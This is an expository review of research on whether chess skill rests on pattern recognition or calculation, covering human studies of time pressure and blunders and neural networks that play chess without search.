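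Gobet's 1998 study compared recognition theories with theories that give more weight to search. Both predict that stronger players choose better moves. If recognition matters most, stronger players should also consider fewer first moves, switch between them less often and start calculating sooner. If search matters most, they should examine many more positions. Gobet gave 48 Swiss players one of de Groot's positions and asked them to think aloud. Masters considered 3.2 different first moves on average, while strong club players considered 6.5. Masters started calculating after about one minute, and the weakest group after four. The groups did not differ reliably in how many positions they examined, although masters looked somewhat further ahead on average.

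A player's rating explained 29% of the variation in the quality of the chosen move. When Gobet controlled for how many positions players examined and how far ahead they looked, rating still explained 18%. So something besides the amount of search must make stronger players better. Recognition is a plausible candidate, but the study didn't measure it directly and used only one position.

Mistakes provide more direct evidence. Pertti Saariluoma gave masters positions with two ways to force checkmate, a short unusual one and a longer familiar one. They usually chose the longer one, which took only a few extra moves. A player who had searched thoroughly would have found the shorter mate, so the masters seem to have chosen their move by recognizing the familiar pattern.

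### Holding's objections

The psychologist Dennis Holding thought that recognition theories overstated the role of memory. His own theory, SEEK (search, evaluation and knowledge), holds that good players look ahead well and judge the resulting positions well. In both, they rely on general knowledge of chess, such as the fact that rooks are strong on files without pawns, rather than on a store of specific patterns.

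Holding pointed out that most of the chunks in Chase and Simon's experiments consisted of pawns, which suggest few moves. Gobet and Simon reply that pawns show where the other pieces belong, as with the knight and the isolated pawn. Holding also considered 50,000 chunks far too many, because a player could use one chunk for the same pattern anywhere on the board. Later experiments contradicted this by showing that chunks include the location of the pieces. Gobet and Simon accept his criticisms of the size of chunks and the speed of storage, and template theory was partly a response to these criticisms.

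In a 1982 experiment, Holding and Robert Reynolds showed players partly random positions for a few seconds. Stronger players remembered these positions no better than weaker ones, but they did better when they searched for the best move. They seemed to be better at calculating even without familiar patterns.

Gobet and Simon answer that the memory test covered only the position on the board. In their theory, recognition also works on every position the player imagines, so familiar patterns could have helped later in the calculation. They add that SEEK doesn't explain how a player with about 35 legal moves knows which few to examine. Holding says masters quickly find a goal and search around it, but he gives no mechanism for finding the goal.

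The second point is a real gap in SEEK. The first is less convincing, because a few moves from a strange position usually lead to another strange position, where patterns should again help less. The first point also makes the theory harder to test. If recognition supports every step of a calculation, better calculation counts as evidence for recognition as well as for search. Both sides accept that strong players use both recognition and search, so they disagree mainly about how much each contributes.

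### Judging a position in five seconds

Chassy and colleagues tested how well players can judge a position at a glance. Their 63 participants ranged from candidate masters, with ratings of 2000 to 2200, to world-class players rated at least 2600. Each participant saw 56 positions for five seconds each and rated them on a seven-step scale from a decisive advantage for Black to a decisive advantage for White. The researchers then measured how many steps each answer was from a strong chess program's evaluation.

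In judgements made after five seconds, candidate masters were off by 1.58 steps on average and world-class players by 1.17. Elo rating explained 44% of the differences in error between players, which is a lot for such quick judgements.

The judgements were rather rough, though. All seven verdicts were equally common, so someone who always answered "equal" would have been off by 12/7, or 1.71 steps, on average. Candidate masters did only slightly better, and even the world-class players missed by more than one step on average. Choosing a move may be easier, because a player only needs to see that one move is better than the others. Five seconds may also leave time for a short calculation, so the study doesn't isolate recognition completely.

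The players made larger errors when there were more pieces on the board. Chassy and colleagues take this as evidence that players build their view of a position from chunks. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart had argued instead that experts grasp a whole situation without identifying its parts. The result doesn't show which view is right, because a crowded position is harder to judge by almost any method.

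Brain imaging gives some support to the idea that experts recognise both patterns and single pieces. Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, asked 8 experts and 15 novices whether a board contained exactly four knights and bishops. The experts were better than the novices at this, but not at deciding whether there were exactly 15 pieces of any kind. Eye-tracking showed that the experts looked straight at the knights and bishops, while novices also looked at irrelevant pieces. On random boards, where the usual arrangements couldn't guide their eyes, the experts still had an advantage because they were better at recognising individual pieces out of the corner of the eye.

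Bilalić and colleagues linked recognising pieces to the region where the occipital and temporal lobes meet, and recognising patterns to areas along a groove on the underside of the brain. Both links appeared on both sides of the brain. This fits the first part of the chunking account, in which knowledge of typical positions guides what the player sees. However, the participants only counted pieces, so the scans can't show how a pattern leads to a move.

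### Fire commanders and other experts

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues found that fire crew commanders made decisions in a similar way. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) reports that the commanders usually thought of only one option, although the researchers had expected them to compare two when under time pressure. The commanders recognised the kind of fire they faced, which brought a plan to mind, and then imagined carrying it out. If the plan seemed to work, they used it. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan, and if they couldn't fix it, they turned to the next most plausible one.

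Klein calls this the recognition-primed decision model. In the simplest case, the commander looks ahead along a single line without searching, like Ben in the chess puzzle. A commander who rejects the first plan still accepts the next one that works, without asking whether another would be better. This saves much sequential thinking, but the commander can miss a better plan that didn't come to mind early. Researchers have since found the same pattern among military commanders and managers of offshore oil installations. Much of this evidence comes from interviews, and people may forget options they considered only briefly.

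Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career studying errors of intuition, worked with Klein to find out when intuitive judgements can be trusted. They adopted Simon's view that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition", and derived two conditions from it. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and good feedback to learn them.

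Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could detect dangerous infections in newborns before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and identified the signs they were using. Some of these signs were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

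Stock prices don't meet the first condition, because any reliable public sign that a share will rise should already have raised its price. Long-term political forecasting probably doesn't meet it either. Philip Tetlock found that experts predicted events no better than untrained newspaper readers. People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who was often right about which patients would develop typhoid because he infected them himself, by examining their tongues without washing his hands between patients.

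People can't reliably tell whether their own intuitions come from skill. A wrong answer can come to mind as quickly as a right one and feel as certain. Kahneman and Klein therefore advise judging an intuition by the environment and the person's experience, and paying little attention to their confidence.

Even real experts are often skilled at only part of their job. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid invoices but poor at spotting fraud. Chess is unusual because every game ends with a clear result and a master rarely meets an entirely new kind of problem. A fire commander with years of experience in house fires, by contrast, may have no pattern to go by in a skyscraper whose steel frame has lost its fireproofing.

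## Do strong players still need to calculate?

In chess, calculation means working through moves and replies in your head, whether you follow one line or compare several. It takes time because players have to imagine the moves one after another, while recognition can bring a move to mind within seconds. Researchers can therefore test how much strong players depend on calculation by giving them less time. If their skill is almost all recognition, they should play nearly as well.

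In traditional tournament games, players have about three minutes per move on average. In blitz, they have about five minutes for the whole game, or 7.5 seconds per move in a 40-move game. Rapid games fall in between.

### Strong play with little time

In an early test in 1988, Gary Klein, who studied the fire commanders, worked with Calderwood and Crandall to compare three masters with three ordinary club players in blitz games and in slower games of 40 moves in 90 minutes. The club players chose worse moves in blitz, but the masters' moves seemed no worse (described in Vidulich and Tsang, 2026, *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*).

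Six players is a very small sample, and the researchers relied on experts to judge the moves. In the slower games, these judgements didn't distinguish the masters from the club players, although the masters' ratings implied that they would beat the club players in almost every game. A measure that misses such a large difference could easily miss any decline in the masters' play in blitz.

Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played four to eight masters and grandmasters at once and had to divide his time among the boards. He performed at a rating of 2646, compared with his usual 2750. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, they call this only slightly weaker and conclude that recognition contributes much more to skill at this level than looking ahead does.

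Whether a drop of 104 points is slight depends on the comparison. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2646 would score about 35% against one rated 2750, so Kasparov when hurried would clearly lose a long match against his usual self. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, note that such a drop would have taken him from first to about tenth in the world at the time. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, later added four more matches and found a median rating of 2682, which gives an expected score of about 40%. But the middle half of the results spanned more than 200 points, so neither figure is precise.

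In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Bruce Burns used many more games, comparing results from three sets of blitz tournaments with the players' ratings. Blitz players have less than 5% of the normal time, yet their blitz rankings correlated with their rankings by rating at 0.8 to 0.9, accounting for 64% to 81% of the variance.

A high correlation shows that mostly the same players do best in both kinds of chess, but not that they play equally well in both. If every player were 300 points weaker in blitz, the order would stay the same and the correlation would be perfect.

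The argument from blitz also assumes that players have little or no time to calculate. Chang and Lane disputed this in *There Is Time for Calculation in Speed Chess* (2016). According to Vidulich and Tsang, Chang and Lane found that blitz players, especially stronger ones, save considerable time for a few selected moves. The stronger players also blundered less often, and their blunders usually took deeper calculation to detect. So success in blitz may depend partly on calculating quickly.

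Burns himself calls search "undoubtedly important". He expected blitz to narrow the gap between stronger and weaker players, but less so among strong players because they rely more on recognition, and his data fitted both predictions. Van Harreveld and colleagues disagree about the strong players. They found that the difference in skill predicted the result less well when players had less time, both in online chess games and in world championship matches. They conclude that slow processes such as search are at least as important for strong players as for weak ones.

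That conclusion may go a little too far. Hurried players make more accidental mistakes and sometimes lose on time, which makes results more random. Skill would then predict results less well even if calculation played no special part in skill.

### More errors in faster games

Another drawback of game results is that both players are usually short of time, so if both play worse by the same amount, the results may hardly change. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst avoided this problem in 2003 by using a chess program to count blunders, which they generally defined as moves at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

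Top grandmasters blundered more often when they had less time per move. In rapid games from six years of a tournament in Monaco, where they had less than 30 seconds per move on average, they made 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves. In games between the same players at about three minutes per move, they made 5.02. For someone who makes 45 moves per game, that is roughly one blunder every 3.2 games compared with one every 4.4. The blunders in the rapid games were also larger, by about half a pawn.

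Chabris and Hearst called the 36.5% increase in blunders substantial. Gobet replied that it is rather small for players who have less than a sixth of the time. He would expect a larger increase if search were the key to their skill and they examined only a sixth as many positions. He also pointed out that a program set to look for blunders misses the small errors that decide many games between top players. Nobody can say whether 36.5% is a lot, he added, without knowing how much the same cut in time affects weaker players.

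Gobet's point about the size of the increase is weaker than it looks, because search has diminishing returns. A chess program that considers moves in the best possible order must examine about six times as many positions to look a single move further ahead. Cutting its time to a sixth would therefore reduce its depth by only a single move. A person who considers two moves at each turn would lose about two and a half moves of depth from the same cut. Even a player who depended heavily on search might therefore make only moderately more blunders.

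Players can also get better at playing quickly. Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic (2010), in *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game*, checked the Monaco rapid games again with a stronger program and found 7.21 blunders per 1,000 moves, compared with 5.84 in rapid games from the same tournament in 2002 to 2007. Jeremic, a grandmaster, thinks the main reason is that the World Chess Federation shortened most tournament games from 2000, so top players had to get used to thinking faster. The later players also had higher ratings, which may explain part of the improvement.

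Vidulich and Tsang made a similar comparison with a larger difference in thinking time. Their 20 grandmasters had an average rating of 2671 and played in both a traditional tournament and a blitz tournament at Wijk aan Zee in the Netherlands in 1998 or 1999. The study used 104 pairs of games, each with one traditional game and one blitz game between the same two opponents. A program measured how much worse each move was than the best one, in pawns, counting small errors as well as large ones. The average loss over all scored moves is the expected blunder per move.

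| | Traditional games | Blitz games |
|---|---|---|
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Expected blunder per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Expected blunder per move, winners only | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Expected blunder per move, losers only | 0.39 | 0.57 |

The expected blunder per move nearly doubled in blitz, and it rose for 18 of the 20 players. Losers made much larger errors than winners at both speeds, so the measure reflects something that decides games. Some players may have taken the blitz event less seriously because it was an addition to the main tournament, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

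The two comparisons agree quite well once we adjust for the different amounts of time. Cutting the time from three minutes to 7.5 seconds halves it about 4.6 times, so each halving raised the expected blunder by about 15%. In the Monaco comparison, each halving raised the number of blunders by about 13%. The measures differ, so the match is partly luck, but both suggest that grandmasters play somewhat worse each time their thinking time is halved, with no sudden collapse.

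Both studies show that grandmasters play worse when they have to hurry. Neither included weaker players, so they don't show whether hurrying harms grandmasters' play more or less than it harms other people's.

### World champions before the time limit

Players also run short of time in slow games. Vidulich and Tsang studied 11 world championship matches between seven champions, from Mikhail Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves and then received another hour. The champions spent more than six minutes per move on moves 11 to 20, but less than two on moves 36 to 40.

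The expected blunder per move rose steadily from move 21 to move 40. It then fell sharply over the next five moves, when the players had more time again and slowed down. The players get the extra time all at once, but the position changes only gradually from move 40 to move 41, so the drop is good evidence that time made the difference.

Moves made so quickly that the match records show zero minutes for them lost less on average than slower moves, except just before the time limit, when they lost much more. The champions were apparently good at seeing which positions needed little thought, but their quick moves became unreliable when they were short of time and had to move quickly in other positions too.

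A fast move isn't always an intuitive one, though. As Vidulich and Tsang acknowledge, players can calculate while their opponent is thinking. If the opponent then makes the expected move, a player can reply at once with a move that took ten minutes to find.

### First thoughts and final choices

In *The role of intuition and deliberative thinking in experts' superior tactical decision-making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) tested how much deliberation helps within a single decision. They gave players five minutes to find the best move in a tactical position while thinking aloud. A program then compared the first move each player mentioned with the player's final choice. The stronger group had an average rating of 2194 and the weaker group 1836.

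Vidulich and Tsang report that both groups' final choices were better than their first ideas, particularly in difficult positions. The stronger players kept their first idea 73% of the time in easy positions, but only 22% of the time in difficult ones. The weaker players kept theirs 50% of the time in easy positions and 25% in difficult ones. If the stronger players had simply trusted the first move that came to mind, they would have changed their minds much less often.

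All the positions were tactical, meaning that a short sequence of forcing moves determined the best move. Calculation probably helps more there than in quiet positions, where the choice is between long-term plans. *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?* (2022) supports this for less skilled players, reporting that they were more vulnerable in tactical positions than in strategic ones, especially under time pressure.

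Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, compared two positions that had each occurred more than 12,000 times on Lichess. In one, the move that looks best at first sight is the best move. In the other, a deep search finds a better move that raises the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. People chose better moves in longer games only in the second position, and the improvement levelled off once they had a moderate amount of time.

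In that position, the weaker players gained most from extra time. The stronger players improved too, but they already chose quite good moves in the fastest games. We would expect this if recognition gives strong players a better starting point and calculation lets weaker players catch up a little. The evidence covers only two positions, so the pattern may not hold for chess in general.

### How far ahead experts look

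De Groot found only small differences in how many moves grandmasters and weaker players searched, but the grandmasters turned to the promising ones much sooner. Gobet recalls that de Groot thought Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

Chassy and Gobet (2011), in *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, give two reasons to be careful with de Groot's result. De Groot mostly compared grandmasters with candidate masters, who are about 600 rating points above the average player. Later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more, although in some of them international masters and grandmasters searched much less than ordinary masters. The difficulty of the positions may also matter, since a grandmaster can solve an easy one without looking far ahead.

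Campitelli and Gobet (2004) tested this explanation with very complex positions. Stronger players looked further ahead and examined more positions, and they did so faster. Strong masters' figures were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. When players had only ten seconds to decide, they behaved as theories of pattern recognition predict. Campitelli and Gobet conclude that experts can use either method and choose the one that fits the task. In Gobet's 1998 experiment, players of different strengths examined similar numbers of positions, but the experiment used only one test position and may have missed this.

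Search is easier to measure in a simpler game. In 2023, Bas van Opheusden and colleagues fitted a computer model to people's moves in a game where the aim is to get four pieces in a row. The planning depth that best fit their moves increased as players became more expert. Kuperwajs and colleagues report that, in the same study, people with more time per move planned deeper but didn't play any better, possibly because they also overlooked more things on the board.

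In a comment on this study, *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) acknowledge that players searched deeper as they improved, and describe the game as relatively simple. Its simplicity may well affect the result. A small game may reward search more than chess does, because it has fewer patterns to learn and its lines are easier to follow to the end.

### Playing a game for the first time

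If planning depth grows with experience, beginners should look ahead very little. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 302 people to play against other beginners in games that were almost all new to them. Most of the 40 games were variations on getting several pieces in a row, with unusual boards or rules, but the participants also played tic-tac-toe.

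Collins and colleagues then compared nearly 10,000 moves with the predictions of three models. One chose moves at random. Another, modelled on experts, searched about five moves ahead and used a detailed evaluation function. The third scored the position after each possible move by how much it helped the player and hindered the opponent, without considering any replies. The third model predicted people's choices best overall and was the best fit in 37 of the 41 games.

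The model did less well on tic-tac-toe, which most people know, and on games where the player who completes a line loses. Towards the end of a game, when fewer moves were left to consider, models that looked further ahead predicted people's moves about as well as this one did.

The expert model also used a different evaluation function, so this comparison doesn't isolate how far people looked ahead. But when other participants judged whether a new game would be fair before playing it, the simple model matched their answers less well if it looked further ahead and was otherwise unchanged. This supports the idea that people start out with very shallow search, at least in games of this familiar type.

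Beginners in these games look one move ahead and judge positions with a crude rule, and people who practise learn to look further. Template theory makes this plausible, because familiar patterns help a player hold imagined positions in memory. Psychologists often describe learning a skill as a change from slow, deliberate thought to fast, automatic action, but learning these games seems to go partly in the opposite direction.

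### Knowing when to think

*Science of Chess* reports that Hikaru Nakamura spent almost 68 minutes on a single move at the 2026 Candidates Tournament. A player who thinks for that long has to make many other moves quickly. Part of a strong player's skill may therefore be knowing when calculation is worth the time.

Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, studied this in 12.5 million games on Lichess. For each position, they used the program Stockfish to find the move that looks best after a search one single move deep and the best move after a search 15 single moves deep. The benefit of computation is

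ΔU = U(best move after deep search) − U(best move after shallow search),

where U is the chance of winning according to the deep search, leaving aside the clock. In one of their examples, the shallow search takes a pawn with the queen. The deep search finds that this leaves the king open to a rook sacrifice and a forced checkmate, so ΔU is large. If both searches choose the same move, ΔU is zero.

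Players thought for longer when the benefit, ΔU, was larger. In games with ten minutes per player, they spent an average of 6.7 seconds more on a move when ΔU was 0.4 than when it was zero. In one-minute games, the difference was about 0.67 seconds. The relationship was modestly stronger among higher-rated players at every speed.

Nobody can know exactly how much thinking will help before doing it, so Russek and colleagues tried a measure that treats the value of each move as uncertain. If three moves look almost equally good but more thought could change the estimated value of each, the expected benefit of thinking is high, even if the move that looked best at first turns out to be right. This measure predicted thinking times better than ΔU did.

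However, Russek and colleagues used the deep search to work out how uncertain each value was, and a player doesn't have that information. They suggest that people might learn to predict the benefit of thinking from features of the position. If so, players would be using something like recognition to decide when to calculate.

Surgeons seem to do something similar. Vidulich and Tsang describe research in which experienced surgeons slowed down or stopped when an operation became difficult or something unexpected happened. They switched off the music and asked the team to stop talking.

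Training can also lead people to deliberate more. In another study that Vidulich and Tsang describe, experienced fire commanders learned to consider their goals and the likely consequences, and to weigh risks against benefits, before acting. They then formed explicit plans more often and responded to unexpected events just as quickly. The commanders in Klein's research may therefore have been able to think a little more without losing time.

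### Differences between players and the best possible play

The Kasparov matches show how recognition could explain most of the differences in strength between players but still not be enough for the best play. People who argue about recognition often fail to separate these two questions. At 2646, Kasparov would score about 93% against an opponent rated 2200, compared with 96% at his usual 2750, so he keeps most of his advantage despite having less time. Against someone as good as his usual self, the same loss of time lowers his expected score from 50% to 35%.

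The evidence clearly shows that recognition alone is not enough for the best play. Grandmasters make more and larger errors in fast games, world champions make worse moves just before the time limit, and strong players often reject their first idea in a difficult position. Gobet accepts this conclusion and disagrees with Chabris and Hearst mainly about how much strength players lose without time to search.

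It is harder to say whether recognition explains most of the differences between players. Performance in blitz correlates with performance in slow chess, and stronger players play well even in the fastest online games. Both findings are consistent with that explanation. But blitz leaves some time to calculate, and stronger players may calculate faster and more accurately. The later studies of search depth also suggest that calculation improves with skill.

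Recognition and calculation may not make separate contributions to a player's skill, because players also use recognition while they calculate. In Gobet's SEARCH model, a simulated player of roughly grandmaster level gets 62% of the moves it considers from templates, 23% from smaller chunks and 15% from general rules of thumb. If people work similarly, losing the patterns they know would also make their calculation worse.

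Players can also remember the results of other people's calculation. Chassy and Gobet call knowledge of chess openings "compiled search", since it contains the results of decades of play and analysis. They compared 76,562 games with a database of known openings and estimate that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. This is close to amortised planning, except that the player stores particular moves and doesn't have to generalise from them. Such knowledge helps only while the game follows a known line. Broader knowledge has limits too. Chassy and Gobet cite experiments in which players did about 200 points worse on positions from openings they didn't normally play.

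All the experiments with fast games probably underestimate how much worse players would play if they couldn't calculate at all, because a blitz player can make ten routine moves in two seconds each and still have nearly a minute for the next one.

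## How well can a network play chess without searching?

Researchers can remove search completely from a neural network's play, whereas they can't stop a person from calculating. They train the network on the results of another program's searches, then use the network's output alone to choose moves.

The best-known experiment of this kind is the 2024 study of amortised planning by Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

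### Learning from Stockfish's searches

Ruoss and colleagues downloaded 10 million games people played on Lichess, which contained about 530 million distinct positions. For every legal move in every position, Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess program, searched for 50 milliseconds and estimated how good the move was. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, which would have taken a single copy of Stockfish about 24 years.

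Stockfish gives its estimates in hundredths of a pawn. A standard formula turns an advantage of c hundredths into a chance of winning:

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368c)).

By this formula, being one pawn ahead is worth 59% and being three pawns ahead is worth 75%.

The team then trained three transformers, with 9 million, 136 million and 270 million parameters, to predict these percentages. The input is one legal move and a 77-character description of the position. The output is a probability for each of 128 equal ranges between 0% and 100%. Training raises the probability of the range containing Stockfish's value and of nearby ranges.

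### From a predicted value to a move

The program runs the network once for each legal move. Each time, it averages the 128 ranges, weighted by their probabilities, to get an expected percentage. It plays the move with the highest expected percentage. For example, if the network gives a knight move a 50% probability of being worth 60 and a 50% probability of being worth 70, the move's expected percentage is 65.

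*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a similar method as emulating a search of depth 1. In their version, the program makes each move and the network scores the resulting position. The DeepMind network receives only the current position and the name of the move, so it must account for the move's effects itself.

Ruoss and colleagues compared both methods with a third, in which the network outputs a move directly in a single run. They trained small networks on 40 million examples each. The two methods that score every move performed about the same, about 250 Elo points above the third. Their main explanation is that the third network learned less from each example, because its examples included only the best move, not how good that move was.

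The extra runs add almost nothing to the serial depth. With enough processors, the program can score all 30 or so moves at once and find the highest score in five rounds of comparisons. The largest network has 16 layers, so a decision takes 16 layers in sequence plus those five rounds.

### Ratings with and without search

Ruoss and colleagues held a tournament in which every pair of programs played 400 games. It included AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. Both can play from the policy alone, from the evaluation of each legal move, or with Monte Carlo tree search. In this tournament, the search ran 400 simulations (cycles of the search) per move. The programs also tried 10,000 Lichess puzzles, and a puzzle counted as solved only if every move matched the solution.

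| Program | Search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind transformer, 9M | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| DeepMind transformer, 136M | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| DeepMind transformer, 270M | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, policy | No | 1777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, evaluation | No | 1992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
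| Leela, evaluation | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms for each legal move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish, 1.5 s per position | Yes | 2935 | 100.0% |

Search adds 566 Elo points to Leela's policy. By the Elo formula, the policy alone would score about 3.7% against the full program. For AlphaZero, the gap is 693 points, which gives an expected score of 1.8%. The 270M transformer is 412 points below the version of Stockfish that labelled its training data, so it would score about 8.5% against that version.

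These losses are much larger than the 104 points that Kasparov lost when he played several strong opponents at once. But Kasparov could still calculate, while the networks don't search at all.

Playing without search doesn't necessarily save time, though it did in DeepMind's tests, where the 270M transformer took an average of 57 milliseconds per position and Leela with 400 simulations took 116. The transformer mainly reduces the number of sequential steps. If Leela evaluates positions one at a time, 400 simulations can require 400 consecutive runs of its network.

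### Humans and bots

On Lichess, the 270M-parameter transformer reached a blitz rating of 2895 in 174 games against people, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level. In 228 games, nearly all against other programs, its rating was only 2299.

They suggest three reasons for the difference. People often resign when they are clearly losing, while bots play on and give the network more chances to make a mistake. People and bots on Lichess also rarely play each other, so the same rating may represent different strengths in the two groups. Finally, bots may punish tactical mistakes that people miss. The third explanation fits the evidence from human blitz, where players short of time make more and larger errors.

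Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the word "grandmaster" for networks like this. Online ratings are well above over-the-board tournament ratings, and nobody has tested these networks in games with traditional time limits. The only other recorded games against a person are five that a newer Leela network won against a player rated above 2100, and a player well below grandmaster level might also have won them. "Very strong against people in online blitz" is a fairer description of the result.

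### Does the overlap rule out memorisation?

Ruoss and colleagues argue that the network can't be relying on memory, since almost every game soon reaches a position that isn't in the training data. They found that 14.7% of the positions in 1,000 new games also occurred in the training data, and most of these were from the opening. Among the puzzles, the figure was 1.33%.

Remembering exact positions can explain very little of the network's puzzle score. Even if the network solved all 133 familiar puzzles from memory, it must have solved about 9,407 of the other 9,867, or 95.3%.

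The network is also too small to store its training data as a plain list. Its 270 million parameters take up about one gigabyte at 32 bits each. The 15.3 billion values in the training data would fill about 13 gigabytes even without the positions they belong to, because each value is one of 128 ranges and takes seven bits to store.

However, the overlap check counts only exact matches. If a position differs from one in the training data by a single pawn on the edge of the board, it counts as new, although the best move may well be the same. The network could have learned a very large number of patterns and what they usually mean for the result, much as chess masters seem to do. That would be recognition, and it would work on new positions as long as they resemble old ones. (The network does play much worse from unusual starting positions.)

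The overlap figures show that the network can predict the results of Stockfish's searches in new positions. They don't support Ruoss and colleagues' further suggestion that the network contains an approximate version of Stockfish's search-based method, because it could make these predictions without using similar steps.

### Do more layers help?

If a network did something like a search across its layers, a deeper one should be able to search further. Ruoss and colleagues tested this with small networks with different numbers of layers but the same number of parameters. They trained the networks on a million games and evaluated them on 1,000 puzzles.

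| Layers | Puzzles solved | Agreement with Stockfish's best move |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

They conclude that depth matters but stops helping at around 16 layers. Depth plausibly matters, since the networks with eight or more layers did far better than the two shallower ones. But with 1,000 puzzles, each score has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points, so the test can't reliably distinguish between 8, 16 and 32 layers. The four-layer network also did much worse than the two-layer one. Depth is unlikely to explain that, so something else, perhaps an unlucky training run, can change the scores by many points.

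All the networks had the same number of parameters, so the deeper ones had to be narrower. The 32-layer network could take twice as many steps as the 16-layer one but could do less in each. The experiment therefore shows how best to divide a fixed number of parameters between depth and width, but not whether extra steps would help a network that kept its width.

The three large transformers allow a rough comparison of width and depth. The 9M and 136M networks both have eight layers, but the second is four times as wide. The 270M network is as wide as the 136M network and has twice as many layers. Widening added 234 Elo points, or about 60 for each doubling of the number of parameters. The one doubling that came from extra layers added 40, with a margin of error of about 22. When *CHSM8* (2026) rated the same networks again in games against Stockfish, the 136M network scored higher than the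 270M network, at 2584 to 2505. These results give little evidence that extra layers improved playing strength more than extra width did.

These results don't settle how much serial depth chess needs. The puzzles vary in length, so the average hides any effect that appears only in long ones. A better test would compare networks of different depths on short and long puzzles separately. Even if depth helped most on the long puzzles, the extra layers might be combining simple patterns into more complex ones rather than searching.

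Some layers may also be needed just to move information across the board. Leela's older networks were convolutional, so in each layer a square exchanges information only with the squares next to it. Information therefore needs at least seven layers to get from one corner to the opposite one, although a bishop can cross in one move. *Transformer Progress* (2024), by the Leela (Lc0) team, reports that these networks often missed ideas involving squares that are far apart. In a transformer, attention can connect any two squares in a single layer, which can free some layers for other work.

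### Blunders and wandering in won positions

Ruoss and colleagues asked players of national master level and above to study the 270M network's games. The players described its style as aggressive, with many sacrifices for long-term advantages. This style worked very well against people. When the network lost to bots, the cause was usually a single tactical mistake.

In one of these games, the network took a pawn with a bishop. The opponent then advanced the pawn next to the bishop by one square, which cut off the bishop's retreat and opened a line for the queen to capture it. A search four single moves deep, counting the bishop's capture, would have found the queen's reply.

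In another game, the network played a rook sacrifice that it evaluated as good for Black. Stockfish evaluated White as better, and the masters agreed after analysing the position. By the network's next move, its own evaluation also favoured White. A short search with the same network could therefore have helped, because its evaluation was more accurate a little later in the line.

A different problem appears when the network is winning easily. The training data give every forced checkmate a value of 100%, whether it takes three moves or ten, so training doesn't favor faster ones. The network also has no record of the moves it has already played, so it can start one winning plan, switch to another and make no progress. In one position, the 9M network could have forced mate in three but played a move that led to mate in five. Each delay leaves more time for a mistake, and the network sometimes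 draws or even loses a game it should have won.

The team added a rule to deal with this. If the five best moves all have a predicted value above 99% and Stockfish confirms the position is winning, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish prefers. The strength reported on Lichess therefore includes a little help from search, but only in games the network had practically won.

The network also can't plan to avoid draws by repetition. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input doesn't include earlier positions. The program can only check whether its next move would complete a repetition.

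Missing information causes the repetition problem and part of the wandering. Better labels and a record of earlier moves might fix much of both without search. The blunders result more directly from not checking what the opponent can do next.

### Chessformer and BT4

Leela's developers have since built stronger searchless networks. Monroe and Chalmers designed a transformer, the Chessformer, that treats each of the 64 squares as a token and learns how pairs of squares relate. A bishop's square may have more to do with the far end of a diagonal than with the square beside it, so the design drops the assumption, built into most language models, that nearby tokens matter most.

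Their largest network has 243 million parameters. Choosing each move in a single forward pass, it reached a rating of 2347 on a scale that sets DeepMind's 270-million-parameter transformer at 2299. It used about a thirtieth as much computation as that transformer.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) improved the way the network represents the board. The resulting network, which the Leela project released as BT4, has 191 million parameters and 15 layers. It reached 2374 with one pass per move and 2466 when it evaluated every legal move.

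BT4 learned from games that an earlier Leela network played against itself, searching 600 positions per move. It learned to predict the same two things as AlphaZero's network, so this is also amortised planning, with training data from Leela's search instead of Stockfish's.

A rating of 2466 nearly equals the 2470 that AlphaZero reached with 400 simulations in DeepMind's tournament. The two figures come from separate tournaments with the same reference point, so the comparison is only approximate. Still, a better network seems to have made up for all of AlphaZero's search.

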